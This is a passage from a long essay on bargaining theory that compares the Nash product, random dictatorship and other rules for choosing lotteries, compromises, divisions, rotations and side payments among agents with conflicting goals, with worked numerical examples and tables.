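If the restaurant reopens, Ann and Bob can again have the meal, which is worth 4 to each. The sum is 4/9 + 4/6 = 1.11, so the meal enters. The best mixture gives it a probability of 90 per cent and the concert 10 per cent, for expected gains of 4.5 and 3.6. We can check this with the test:

- Concert: 1/2 × 9/4.5 = 1.
- Meal: 1/2 × (4/4.5 + 4/3.6) = 1.
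- Hike: 1/2 × 6/3.6 = 0.83.

The concert and the meal both score 1, and the hike drops out because it scores less. In the original example, the meal dropped out instead, because the concert was worth 1 to Bob and the hike was worth 1 to Ann. Those small extra gains were enough for a lottery between the concert and the hike to beat the meal.

Although the weights don't affect whether a compromise enters, they do affect how much probability it gets. Suppose two agents each get 1 from their own action and 0.6 from the compromise, and agent 1 has weight 0.9. The sum is 1.2, so the compromise enters. Agent 1's action also stays in, so it must score exactly 1 in the test: 0.9 × 1/U_1 = 1, which means U_1 = 0.9. If agent 1's action has probability q and the compromise has the rest, then

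q + 0.6(1 − q) = 0.9,

which gives q = 0.75. The compromise has probability 0.25, so agent 2 expects 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15. Agent 2's own action scores 0.1/0.15 = 0.67 and drops out.

The table shows what happens at other weights. The last column gives the choice that maximises the weighted sum of the gains.

| Weights | Chance of agent 1's action | Chance of the compromise | Expected gains | Expected gains without the compromise | Largest weighted sum |
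|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0% | 100% | 0.60, 0.60 | 0.50, 0.50 | Compromise |
| 0.7, 0.3 | 25% | 75% | 0.70, 0.45 | 0.70, 0.30 | Agent 1's action |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 75% | 25% | 0.90, 0.15 | 0.90, 0.10 | Agent 1's action |

In the last two rows, the compromise helps only the weaker agent. By the test, a single-objective action that stays in the mixture must score 1, so its agent gets exactly w_i v_i, the same as without the compromise. The compromise therefore benefits only agents whose own actions have dropped out. In the last row, agent 1 splits its 0.9 share into 0.75 for its own action and 0.15 for the compromise, while agent 2 assigns its whole 0.1 share to the compromise.

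The weighted sum's threshold for choosing a compromise depends on the weights. Börgers and Postl set each agent's utility to 1 for the favourite and 0 for the last choice, and write t_1 and t_2 for the agents' utilities of the middle option. With equal weights, the sum favours the compromise when t_1 + t_2 > 1, as the product does. If agent 1 has a larger weight λ, the condition becomes λt_1 + (1 − λ)t_2 > λ. At λ = 0.9, a compromise worth 0.6 to both fails this test, so the sum selects agent 1's favourite and agent 2 gets nothing.

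A compromise can also replace a lottery entirely, because the product selects a lottery only when no available action is better for everyone. Suppose the ten agents could visit a market that gives each of them 11 per cent of what their own action would yield. These shares sum to 1.1, which is above 1, so the market enters the mix. It then takes all the probability, because each agent's own action scores 0.1/0.11 = 0.91, which is below 1. If the market gave each agent 9 per cent, the shares would sum to 0.9 and the agents would never go there.

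The choice can depend on whether the product multiplies the agents' gains or their "decision shares", an alternative considered in *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026). In a bandit problem, a decision-maker repeatedly picks one of several options with uncertain rewards, and an agent's decision share is the probability that the pick is one of that agent's favourites. If everyone wants something different, maximising either product gives each agent's favourite the same probability. But maximising the product of decision shares gives no probability to a compromise that is nobody's favourite, even one that would give every agent 99 per cent of their best gain.

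### The temptation to understate a compromise

If all the actions are single-objective, an agent gains nothing by exaggerating how much its favourite is worth, because v_i doesn't affect the mixture. When there is a compromise, an agent can gain by misreporting. Suppose the two agents have equal weights and each get 0.6 from the compromise. If both are honest, the rule chooses the compromise with certainty. If agent 1 claims that the compromise is worth only 0.45 to it, the rule gives agent 1's own action a probability of 1/11. Agent 1's true expected gain rises to 0.64, and agent 2's falls to 0.55.

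Changing the rule wouldn't entirely solve the problem. Börgers and Postl prove that if each agent's value for the compromise is private and could be anything between 0 and 1, no rule can both always choose the option with the largest weighted sum and make honesty the best policy. In their numerical results, however, the best rules that do reward honesty lose surprisingly little. Brandl and colleagues cite Aanund Hylland's broader theorem that agents can gain by misrepresenting their preferences under every efficient rule except a dictatorship.

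### The share that each agent is sure to expect

The test also gives every agent a guarantee. Let a be agent i's favourite action, with value v_i, and suppose that no action leaves anyone below the disagreement point. Then every term in the sum Σ w_j u_j(a)/U_j is zero or positive. The whole sum is at most 1, so agent i's own term is too:

w_i v_i/U_i ≤ 1, and therefore U_i ≥ w_i v_i.

Each agent i expects at least a fraction w_i of its best possible gain. If some actions harm other agents, the same proof works with the best gain defined as the most that agent i could expect from a mixture that leaves nobody below the disagreement point.

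Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2017), in *Fair mixing*, call the equal-weight version individual fair share. They study agents who either like or dislike each outcome, so an agent's utility is the probability of an outcome it likes. With n agents, each is guaranteed a utility of at least 1/n. They argue that each agent owns an equal share of the decision and could use it on an outcome it likes.

If every agent wants something different, this guarantee alone determines the mixture. Each p_i must be at least w_i, and both sets of numbers sum to 1, so p_i = w_i for every agent. We could therefore get the same mixture without using the product, by requiring only that every agent expects at least its share.

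Some well-known rules don't guarantee each agent a fair share, meaning one nth of their best gain. Karos and Rachmilevitch (2019), in *The midpoint-constrained egalitarian bargaining solution*, point out that the egalitarian solution, which equalises the agents' gains, can give an agent less than that. In the extreme case of the ten resources, the agent who wants bananas would expect about a ninth of a banana under that rule, compared with a fair share of 100. Karos and Rachmilevitch therefore propose considering only allocations that give everyone a fair share and choosing the one closest to the egalitarian allocation. In the banana example, the only allocation that gives everyone a fair share is the equal lottery.

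*Axiomatic bargaining theory* (2025) calls the guarantee midpoint domination and lists it among five "classical and uncontroversial axioms". A relative utilitarian would disagree. In the original example with the concert, the meal and the hike, the relative utilitarian choice was the concert for certain, which gave Bob 1 out of a possible 6.

Together with independence of irrelevant alternatives, the guarantee also singles out the Nash solution in general. Hervé Moulin published this theorem in 1983, and Rachmilevitch describes it in *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions*.

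For two agents, the proof uses the separating line from Nash's own argument. In the original units, this line passes through the Nash solution (U_1, U_2) and meets the axes at 2U_1 and 2U_2. If we enlarge the problem to include everything up to the line, the agents are in complete conflict, and their best gains are 2U_1 and 2U_2. In this larger problem, only the midpoint, (U_1, U_2), satisfies the guarantee, and it corresponds to a fair coin toss between the agents' best outcomes. By independence, it is also the solution to the original problem.

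de Clippel (2004), in *An Axiomatization of the Nash Bargaining Solution*, replaces independence with a condition on the disagreement point. If the disagreement point moves part of the way towards the agreement along a straight line, the agreement must stay the same. This condition and the guarantee also lead to the Nash solution, although with more than two agents the proof requires a feasible set without corners on its efficient boundary. It may appeal to people who accept the guarantee but doubt independence.

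### Random dictatorship and other rules

Random dictatorship draws one agent at random, with probability equal to its weight, and takes that agent's favourite action. If each agent wants a different action, action i has probability w_i, the same as in the Nash solution.

Brandl and colleagues describe an Italian tax programme that resembles this rule, with money in place of probability. Taxpayers can direct 0.5 per cent of their income tax to one non-profit organisation, and in 2017 more than 10 million of them directed over 300 million euros. If each taxpayer valued only one organisation, maximising the Nash product, with each taxpayer weighted by the amount they direct, would give the same distribution.

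The two rules can choose differently when a compromise is available. Random dictatorship never chooses an option that is nobody's favourite, so the two agents with equal weights would expect 0.5 each instead of the 0.6 they would get from the compromise. De Clippel considers this inefficiency the only reason to amend random dictatorship.

However, the Nash solution is not always better for every agent than random dictatorship. In an example adapted from de Clippel, one action gives both agents a gain of 1, and another gives agent 1 a gain of 2 and agent 2 nothing. With equal weights, the Nash solution always picks the first action, so agent 1 gains 1, which is the guaranteed half of its best gain. Under random dictatorship, agent 1 would choose the second action and agent 2 the first, so agent 1 would gain 2 or 1 with equal probability, an average of 1.5.

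The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also agrees with the Nash solution if everyone wants something different and the weights are equal. Agent i's expected gain is a fraction p_i of its best gain. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution makes these fractions equal, so each is 1/n.

In complete conflict, every other rule that is efficient, symmetric and independent of units also chooses the equal lottery. If we choose units so that each agent's best gain is 1, swapping the agents leaves the feasible set unchanged, so such a rule must give each agent a gain of 1/n. Rachmilevitch makes this point for two agents. The equal lottery therefore doesn't depend here on independence of irrelevant alternatives or on individual monotonicity, the two axioms that divide Nash's supporters from those of Kalai and Smorodinsky.

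Rules for dividing a budget give the same result. *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division* (2026) describes several rules for voters who approve or disapprove of each project. One of them, the fair utilitarian rule, gives each voter control of an equal share of the money and directs that share towards projects with wide support. If each voter approves a different project, this rule, the Nash product and the egalitarian rule all fund the projects equally.

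Relative utilitarianism is the exception. Its sum of rescaled gains is

Σ p_i v_i/v_i = Σ p_i = 1.

The total is 1 for every mixture, so the rule ranks them all equally. It permits both the equal lottery and giving one agent its favourite action for certain. With unequal weights, the total becomes Σ w_i p_i, and the agent with the largest weight gets its favourite action for certain.

This indifference is fragile. Rachmilevitch describes a family of rules for two agents, due to the economist Joel Sobel, that connects all three solutions. After scaling each agent's best gain to 1, the rules maximise

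[(x_1^a + x_2^a)/2]^{1/a},

where x_1 and x_2 are the scaled gains and a is at most 1. Setting a = 1 gives relative utilitarianism. As a approaches 0, the solution approaches Nash's, and as a falls without limit, it approaches Kalai and Smorodinsky's.

In complete conflict, x_1 + x_2 can be at most 1, and for every rule with a below 1, only a fair coin flip between the two agents' options gets the highest score. At a = 0.99, choosing one option with certainty still scores about 0.993 times as much as the coin flip, while under the Nash product it scores zero. Rules with the same best lottery therefore differ greatly in how much they penalize the alternatives.

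## What does each agent receive when an action is drawn from the mixture?

If ten agents have equal weights and each wants something different, each agent's expected gain is a tenth of its best gain. But when the group draws an action, one agent gets everything it wanted and the other nine get nothing.

Economists call a judgement "ex ante" if it concerns the agents' prospects before the draw, and "ex post" if it concerns what they have afterwards. The equal lottery treats the ten agents equally ex ante and very unequally ex post. *Randomized Online Fair Division* (2026) makes the same distinction for goods that arrive one at a time. If a rule picks each recipient at random with equal chances, nobody expects to prefer another agent's goods to their own. But randomising doesn't help with a guarantee that must hold in every outcome. If a random rule offers such a guarantee for every sequence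 of goods that doesn't depend on the draws, some non-random rule does too, intuitively because the guarantee would still hold if the draws were fixed in advance.

### Repeated draws

Suppose the ten agents face the same choice many times and make a fresh draw each time. An agent wins a draw if its own action comes up. A given agent loses ten draws in a row with probability 0.9^10, or about 0.35, so after ten draws an average of 3.5 agents still have nothing. All ten agents win within ten draws only if each wins exactly once. This happens in 10! of the 10^10 equally likely sequences of winners, a probability of about 0.0004.

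We can also work out how long it takes until everyone has won. Once k agents have won, the next draw produces a new winner with probability (10 − k)/10, so the average wait for a new winner is 10/(10 − k) draws. Adding up these waits gives

10 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10) ≈ 29.3 draws.

Ten of these draws are spent waiting for the last agent to receive something. Even after 29 draws, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one agent has still received nothing.

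An agent's share is the fraction of draws it has won. After T draws, the share has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of

√(0.1 × 0.9/T) = 0.3/√T.

| Draws | Mean share | Standard deviation of the share | Chance that a given agent has nothing | Chance that everyone has won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30 points | 90% | 0% |
| 10 | 10% | 9.5 points | 35% | 0.04% |
| 30 | 10% | 5.5 points | 4% | 63% |
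| 100 | 10% | 3 points | 0.003% | 99.97% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.9 points | almost 0% | almost 100% |

Although the shares converge, the gap between two agents' numbers of wins tends to grow. After T draws, the difference has a standard deviation of √(0.2T), which is about 4.5 after 100 draws and 45 after 10,000. More draws therefore reassure an agent that cares about its share of wins, but not one that cares about how many wins it is behind.

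Agents with small weights also face more risk relative to what they expect to receive. For an agent with weight w, the standard deviation divided by the mean is √((1 − w)/(wT)) after T draws. This ratio falls to 0.1 after 100 draws when w = 0.5, after 900 when w = 0.1, and after 9,900 when w = 0.01.

Aziz and colleagues think fairness requires a mixture when decisions are frequent and the stakes are low, as in scheduling a club's weekly meetings. For rare decisions with high stakes, they describe a single certain outcome as the traditional ideal and randomisation as second best. If the agents can take turns in a fixed order, each wins once in every ten rounds, without the long waits that independent draws can cause.

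### Averaging before or after multiplying

The Nash product averages each agent's utility over the draw and then multiplies the averages. We could instead multiply the agents' realised utilities and then average this product over the draw. With ten agents and a single draw, the product of expected utilities is positive for the equal lottery and zero for any certain action. But the realised product is zero whichever action is drawn, so its expected value is zero for every mixture and can't rank them.

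Giving the losers a small positive utility breaks this tie, but a lottery still can't have a higher expected product than the best single action, because its expected product is an average of its actions' products. Take the ten resources again, with the thousandfold yield of bananas, and suppose that each agent keeps 0.01 of a unit when it loses. The realised product is then 1,000 times as large for bananas as for any other resource, so the expected product is largest if the group always chooses bananas. The mixture that maximises the product of expected utilities changes much less, giving bananas a probability of 10.9 per cent and every other resource 9.9 per cent.

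Over many draws, the expected product of the agents' totals gets proportionally closer to the product of their expected totals. If each win is worth 1, each agent expects a total of 1 after ten draws, so the product of the expected totals is 1. The expected product of the actual totals is only about 0.0004, because the product is zero unless every agent has won. The expected product rises to 63 per cent of the product of expectations after 100 draws, and to 96 per cent after 1,000.

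The same choice of order arises in multi-objective reinforcement learning, where a program learns which actions to take from rewards that are lists of numbers, one for each goal. A function "scalarises" a list by turning it into a single number. Under scalarised expected returns (SER), we average the returns over many runs before applying the function, while under expected scalarised returns (ESR), we apply the function to each run's returns before averaging. *Multi-User Dueling Bandits* (2026) notes that researchers have used both orders with Nash's product.

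*AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) compares SER and ESR in an example with two goals and three actions, whose returns are (9, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 9). A coin toss between the first and last actions gives each goal an expected return of 5. The product of these expected returns is 25, so the coin toss is best under SER. ESR instead uses the product of the returns from each action. These products are 9, 16 and 9, so ESR selects the middle action with certainty.

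ESR also accounts for what each goal has already received. If the first goal starts with 2, the totals become (11, 1), (6, 4) and (3, 9). Their products are 11, 24 and 27, so ESR now selects the action that most helps the second goal. Over repeated draws, ESR would favour agents that have not yet won.

The appropriate order depends partly on how often the policy will run. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, give the example of a company that processes large numbers of videos every day and cares about average power use and speed, which suits SER. A patient who undergoes a treatment once cares about the result of that treatment, which suits ESR. If the scalarising function is a weighted sum, the two orders always agree. Otherwise they can differ widely. In an example from *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014), one policy has 1.5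 times the expected return of another on both goals, but its scalarised return is zero in every run.

*Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes further and argues that fairness between goals requires SER, because maximising expected welfare can't ensure that the goals fare equally well. The argument is reasonable for a policy that runs many times, but if the policy runs only once, a goal can have a fair expected return and still get nothing.

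Mertens and colleagues add that a single problem can involve several timescales. In their example, three workers handle toxic substances, and the daily dose, the monthly dose and the average dose over years can each cause separate harm. A schedule that equalises the long-run averages could still expose someone to a dangerous dose on one day. Similarly, an agent that needs food could win close to a tenth of 1,000 draws yet starve during the first 30.

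However, there is an argument for averaging first even when there will be only one draw. In the example from Kim and colleagues, suppose the returns are the utilities of two agents, measured by the agents' choices between lotteries. Both agents then prefer the coin toss, which is worth 5 to each, to the middle action, which is worth 4, but ESR would still choose the middle action. It would also choose the meal in the original example of Ann and Bob, although both prefer a draw that gives the concert a probability of 0.38 and the hike 0.62. This argument doesn't apply if the returns are quantities such as power use or speed, since an agent might care a lot about how these vary around the average.

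Kim and colleagues propose a more general rule that can allow for both concerns. It transforms the returns from each run, averages the transformed values, and then combines the averages. For example, we could take the square root of each return and combine the averages with the Nash product. The coin toss then gives each goal (3 + 1)/2 = 2 and the middle action gives each √4 = 2, so they tie. With logarithms instead of square roots, the middle action wins.

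I think this separates two questions that the choice between SER and ESR conflates. The first transformation can express how much each agent dislikes risk to itself, and the final step determines how the group balances one agent against another. If the first transformation turns returns into the agents' own utilities, the rule is the Nash product of expected utilities. The remaining disagreement is about whether an unequal result is bad for reasons beyond each agent's attitude to risk.

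### Is an equal chance fair in itself?

Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, argued that the fairness of the procedure matters as well as the result. In his example, as Epstein and Segal (1992) describe it in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, a government has one indivisible good and two identical people, A and B. It can give the good to A or toss a fair coin to decide between them.

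Suppose society is indifferent between A having the good and B having it. The independence axiom then implies that the coin toss is no better than giving the good to A, because both outcomes of the toss are equally good. Diamond thought the toss could be strictly better because it gives B a fair chance, so he rejected the axiom for social decisions. *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence* shows that even very weak requirements of ex ante fairness are inconsistent with independence.

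The Nash product also favours the coin toss, as in Peitler's example of the arbitrator.

The usual reply is that only final outcomes matter. With or without the toss, one person ends up with the good and the other doesn't. Likewise, every mixture leaves one of the ten agents with everything and the other nine with nothing. This is a reason to be indifferent between the equal lottery and a certain action, but not to prefer the certain action.

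*Ex-ante versus Ex-post* (2026) distinguishes the largest expected cost to any agent, which is an ex ante measure, from the expected value of the largest cost, which is an ex post one. If an agent's cost is 1 when it loses and 0 when it wins, the equal lottery reduces the largest expected cost from 1 to 0.9, while the expected largest cost is 1 under every mixture. So when the agents are in complete conflict, we can improve the ex ante measure without making the ex post one worse. A trade-off arises only when some action gives several agents a reasonable result, like the action that gives 4 to each of two goals. In other problems, such as dividing several goods, some methods meet an exact standard of fairness before the draw and a weaker one afterwards.

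People also have practical reasons for drawing lots. Epstein and Segal recall the trial of Holmes, a seaman who helped force some passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a shipwreck in 1841. Judge Baldwin thought the victims should have been chosen by lot, partly because this puts people with equal rights on an equal footing and partly because it prevents favouritism. Preventing favouritism is not a reason to draw lots if the decision-maker is known to be impartial, as Peitler argued about the biased arbitrator. Only the argument from equal rights supports Diamond's view that an equal chance has value in itself.

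*What is the general Welfare?* (2025) points out that society accepts randomised experiments, which treat people equally before the draw and unequally after it. This seems to me weak evidence for Diamond, because an experiment needs the unequal treatment in order to teach us something. The paper also quotes the economists Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz, who remarked in 1980 that some people would consider an ex ante standard for taxation unacceptable, or even unconstitutional.

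John Harsanyi, whose theorem Diamond was criticising, rejected the moral value of lotteries and added that even if they had value, artificial ones would be unnecessary, because accidents of birth already amount to a "great biological lottery". Epstein and Segal reply that they recommend a lottery only between options that society considers equally good. An earlier lottery, whether natural or artificial, can change that judgement, because a person who has already had a fair chance may no longer have an equal claim. They therefore agree with Harsanyi that a natural lottery can replace an artificial one. However, their theory doesn't specify how far back to count such lotteries, which could matter to someone born with poor health.

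Epstein and Segal replace independence with two other conditions. The first, which independence also implies, is that if society considers two options equally good, it must be indifferent between a lottery that gives them probabilities p and 1 − p and one that swaps those probabilities. The second, which independence rules out, is that if society considers two options equally good but the agents disagree about which is better, society must strictly prefer an even lottery to either option. Together with continuity and a strong form of the Pareto condition, these conditions imply that society maximises a quadratic function of the agents' expected utilities, which is a weighted sum of the utilities, their squares and their pairwise products.

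The Nash product is one of these functions for two agents with equal weights, but not for three, because it then multiplies three utilities together. Suppose one option gives three agents utilities of (1, 1, 4) and another gives them (2, 2, 1), so that both have a product of 4. If the first option has probability 1/3 and the second 2/3, the product of the expected utilities is 5.56, but if the probabilities are swapped, it is 5.33. Epstein and Segal would regard this difference as a bias between options that the group considers equally good.

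Their approach does lead to the equal lottery for ten agents in complete conflict, if it treats the agents symmetrically. With each agent's best gain set to 1, the symmetric quadratic function becomes

1 − (1 − A) Σ p_i²,

where A is a constant of at least 0 and less than 1. This is largest when every p_i is 1/10. But in general the quadratic function depends on the units of utility, so to treat the agents symmetrically in this way, we would first have to decide how their utilities compare.

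## When do dividing, taking turns or trading do better than a lottery?

The ten agents who each want a different resource draw lots because the group can take only one action at a time. Groups can often split a budget, take turns, settle several decisions in one bargain or pay each other compensation instead. If one of these options leaves every agent better off than the lottery does, it has a higher Nash product.

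The description "ten agents who want ten different resources" fits three situations, and they call for different choices:

- Separate inputs: each resource comes from its own source, so producing pearls takes nothing away from bananas. Every agent can have its best gain at the same time. There is no conflict, and adding and multiplying lead to the same choice.
- A common input that the group can divide: all ten resources need the same money or the same hours of work. More pearls mean fewer bananas, but the group can produce some of each.
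- One indivisible action: the group must take a single action as a whole. This is the case in which the ten agents draw lots.

Mixing up these situations can greatly reduce what agents get. If agents with separate inputs drew lots, each would expect a tenth of what it could have had, and nobody would gain from the loss.

### Dividing a common input

Suppose the group has one unit of input, such as a day's work, and gives agent i's goal a share x_i of it. The shares sum to 1. The share produces a gain of

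v_i x_i^α,

where v_i is the gain from the whole input and α is the same positive number for every agent. If α = 1, half the input produces half the gain. If α = 1/2, returns diminish, and a quarter of the input is enough for half the gain. If α = 2, returns increase, and half the input produces only a quarter of the gain.

The logarithm of the Nash product is then

Σ w_i log(v_i x_i^α) = Σ w_i log v_i + α Σ w_i log x_i.

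The first sum on the right doesn't depend on the division, and the factor α doesn't affect which division is best. The best division therefore maximizes Σ w_i log x_i, as the best lottery did, so x_i = w_i. Each agent's share of the input equals its weight, however productive its goal is.

But dividing gives agent i a fraction w_i^α of its best gain, while the lottery gives it a fraction w_i. Since w_i is less than 1, dividing is better for every agent if α is below 1 and worse if α is above 1, so the agents don't need a bargaining rule to choose between the two. The table shows the results for ten agents with equal weights, as fractions of each agent's best gain.

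| α | Gain from dividing equally | Expected gain from the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

The table also shows how the three situations are related. As α approaches 0, a small share of the input produces nearly the full gain, almost as if the agents had separate inputs. As α grows, anything less than the whole input becomes almost worthless, as with an indivisible action.

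A group could also draw lots between several divisions, but with a common α this never helps. Under the lottery agent i expects w_i v_i, so in the test for the best mixture a division scores

Σ w_i v_i x_i^α/(w_i v_i) = Σ x_i^α.

If α is at least 1, this is at most Σ x_i = 1, so no division can improve on the lottery. If α is below 1, each agent would rather have the average of several shares for certain than get one of them at random, so there is no reason to draw lots.

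Many projects need some input before they produce anything, and have diminishing returns after that. Combining division with a lottery can work best for such projects. If each of the ten goals needs a tenth of the budget to get started, and its gain is the square root of what it receives beyond that, dividing the budget equally among all ten uses it up on starting them and produces nothing. A lottery for the whole budget gives each agent, on average, a tenth of its best gain. The best plan is to draw five goals at random and divide the budget equally among them, which gives each agent a sixth of its best gain on average.

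The shares also move away from the weights if the agents' returns differ. With a separate exponent α_i for each agent, the best share is proportional to w_i α_i. Suppose two agents have equal weights, but the first has constant returns (α = 1) and the second has α = 1/2. The first gets two thirds of the input and 67 per cent of its best gain, while the second gets one third of the input and 58 per cent of its best gain. The second agent gets less input because the same percentage increase in input raises its gain by a smaller percentage. The more cautious candidate country did worse in the tariff negotiation for the same reason. An agent can therefore benefit from hiding how quickly its returns diminish.

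### Taking turns

Rotation divides time instead of money. The group still takes one indivisible action in each round, but over ten rounds each of ten agents can have its own action once. If the rounds are alike and an agent's gains add up over them, rotation has constant returns, so each agent gets exactly a tenth of what it would get from having its way every time. Independent draws would give each agent the same expected gain, but with variance that rotation avoids. Two agents with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 would have their way in seven and three rounds out of ten, respectively.

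If changing over takes time, longer turns waste less of it but make people wait longer. Suppose ten people take turns using a workshop that is open 40 hours a week, and each new user needs an hour to set up. With four-hour turns, the group loses a quarter of its time to setup. With week-long turns, it loses only 2.5 per cent, but the last person waits nine weeks for a first turn.

If the agents value early gains more than later ones, taking turns leaves those who go later worse off. If each round counts for 10 per cent less than the one before and the rotation repeats for ever, the agent who goes first receives 15.4 per cent of the total value and the agent who goes last receives 5.9 per cent. The group can restore equal expectations by drawing lots for the order, so rotation doesn't always remove the lottery, but it does lower the stakes because nobody risks being left with nothing.

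### Bargaining over several decisions at once

Rotation gives each agent a fixed share of the rounds, even if some rounds matter much more to one agent than to another. Suppose Ann and Bob are planning a trip together and disagree about where to go and which car to hire. Ann values getting her way at 10 for the destination and 1 for the car, while Bob values getting his way at 1 for the destination and 10 for the car. Neither gains anything from a decision that goes the other's way.

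If Ann and Bob bargain over each decision separately, their interests conflict completely both times, so they toss a fair coin for each. Each person expects 10/2 + 1/2 = 5.5. If they bargain over both decisions together, Ann can choose the destination and Bob the car, which gives each of them 10 without a lottery. The product of their expected payoffs rises from 30.25 to 100.

The improvement comes from differences in the agents' priorities, so it shrinks as their priorities become more alike. If the destination were worth 20 to Bob and the car 3, both friends would care mainly about the destination. Two coin tosses would give Ann 5.5 and Bob 11.5. In the best joint bargain, Bob chooses the car and Ann has a 57.5 per cent chance of choosing the destination, so she expects 5.75 and he still expects 11.5. If Bob valued the two decisions in the same 10 to 1 ratio as Ann, bargaining over both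 together would not raise anyone's expected gain.

The test for the best mixture gives a rule for any number of decisions in which at most one agent can get its way. Let u_i be what a particular decision is worth to agent i, and let U_i be the agent's expected gain from all the decisions together. Each decision then goes to the agent with the largest

w_i u_i/U_i,

and the group needs a lottery only where agents tie. The ratio u_i/U_i measures how much a decision matters to an agent compared with everything else it expects to get.

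Garrabrant applies the idea to one person's time. The person has the two goals from Garrabrant's earlier example, saving the world with weight 2/3 and playing video games with weight 1/3, and could be in any of five possible worlds. In world i, an hour of work is i times as likely to save the world as in world 1. If the person spends a fraction p_i of their time on work in world i, the gain for the saving goal is proportional to p_1 + 2p_2 + 3p_3 + 4p_4 + 5p_5, and the gain for the gaming goal is 5 − (p_1 + p_2 + p_3 + p_4 + p_5).

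With a separate bargain in each world, he would work two thirds of the time everywhere, for gains of 10 and 1.67. With a single bargain across all five, he only plays in worlds 1 and 2 and only works in the other three, for gains of 12 and 2, both 20 per cent higher. This agrees with the rule above, by which an hour of work in world i scores (2/3) × i/12 = i/18 and an hour of games scores (1/3)/2 = 3/18. Work scores higher in worlds 4 and 5, games score higher in worlds 1 and 2, and the two tie in world 3.

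Garrabrant thinks this solution overlooks something about the desire to play. Someone in world 5 who works all day gets no enjoyment from the games he would have played in world 1. Garrabrant therefore replaces the gaming goal with five goals, one for each world, and gives each a weight of 1/15. The saving goal still cares about all five worlds equally. At the best point, an hour of work and an hour of games must score the same in every world where the person does both:

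(2/3) × i/A = (1/15)/(1 − p_i),

where A is the saving goal's gain. The solution is A = 10 and p_i = (i − 1)/i.

| | Separate bargains | One bargain, one gaming goal | One bargain, five gaming goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent on work in world 1 | 67% | 0% | 0% |
| World 2 | 67% | 0% | 50% |
| World 3 | 67% | 100% | 67% |
| World 4 | 67% | 100% | 75% |
| World 5 | 67% | 100% | 80% |
| Gain of the saving goal | 10 | 12 | 10 |
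| Total gain from games | 1.67 | 2 | 2.28 |

With five gaming goals, the saving goal gets no more than it would from separate bargains. The gaming goals in worlds 1 and 2 benefit, but those in worlds 4 and 5 would have done better bargaining separately. Each would have received a third of the time, instead of a quarter in world 4 and a fifth in world 5. Garrabrant mentions a possible argument for playing even more than this solution allows, which is that the versions of the person in other worlds aren't present to enforce the bargain.

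A large bargain also requires foresight. Ann and Bob knew both decisions in advance, but a group that wants to trade over many years has to assign probabilities to decisions it hasn't yet faced, and its members may disagree about those probabilities. Separate bargains don't require these probabilities, but they miss the gains from trade. Proposals to let moral theories bargain with one another involve the same choice between one large bargain and separate ones.

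### Side payments

Agents with only one decision to make can still trade if they have something else to offer, such as money. Suppose two agents have equal weights and must choose between an action worth 10 to agent 1 only and an action worth 4 to agent 2 only, with gains measured in money they can pay each other. The lottery gives them expected gains of 5 and 2. If they instead always take the first action and agent 1 pays half of the 10 to agent 2, each gets 5.

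Economists call such a transfer a side payment. With unlimited side payments, agents can divide the total value V of any action in any way. The weighted product is largest when agent i receives w_i V, by the same calculation as for dividing an input, and a larger V is better for everyone. The group therefore takes the action with the largest sum and uses the product only to divide the value. Maximizing the sum and maximizing the product now lead to the same action, because the currency provides an exchange rate between the agents' utilities, which their preferences alone could not.

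If all ten resources sold for a dollar an item, for example, the agents would always produce 1,000 bananas and take 100 dollars each. The agent who wants bananas already expected 100 of them from the lottery, so he gains nothing on average. The other nine, who each expected a tenth of an item from the lottery, get all the benefit. In general, the agent with the most valuable action expects w_i v_i with or without payments. He has no reason to object to the trade, but he may well hold out for better terms.

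*The Geometric Importance of Side Payments*, an online essay, gives an extreme example of this. Alice and Bob must agree on how to split 100 tokens, which Alice can exchange for a cent each and Bob for 10 million dollars each. Without side payments, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both give each of them 50 tokens, worth 50 cents to Alice and 500 million dollars to Bob. With side payments, Bob exchanges all the tokens for a billion dollars and gives Alice half.

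Readers of the essay raised two objections. The first was that half the money isn't a fair share for Alice. If she could also exchange tokens for 10 million dollars each, an equal split would still give her 500 million, so her ability to exchange tokens wouldn't increase her share. The author answered that nobody should use her exchange rate anyway, and that the billion dollars depend equally on both people's consent. (If Bob had paid to obtain his better rate, he should first get his costs back.) The second objection was that a rational Alice shouldn't expect more than one dollar, the most she could get without payments. The author replied that refusal would leave Bob with nothing too, so their positions are symmetric.

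The replies are convincing if consent is all that matters, as it is in Nash's model. Someone who thinks that productive ability creates a claim will side with the first objection. The essay also argues that side payments let us compare people's utilities, since Bob's offer of 5 million dollars for a token shows that he values it more than Alice does. But the offer shows only that he will pay more, and a rich person might outbid a poor one for something the poor person values more. The essay concedes that honest bids measure value only if everyone has enough money. The trade doesn't require a comparison of utilities, only that both people accept the price.

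#### When payment is difficult

The example with gains of 10 and 4 assumes that the agents have what economists call quasilinear preferences, meaning that a unit of currency is worth the same to an agent whatever else happens. It also assumes that agent 1 has enough currency and that agent 2 can enforce payment.

Suppose agent 1 can pay at most 2. The best plan is then for agent 1 to pay the 2 whichever action is drawn, and for the agents still to draw lots, now with an 85 per cent chance of the first action. Agent 1 expects 10 × 0.85 − 2 = 6.5 and agent 2 expects 4 × 0.15 + 2 = 2.6, so each does 30 per cent better than under the plain lottery.

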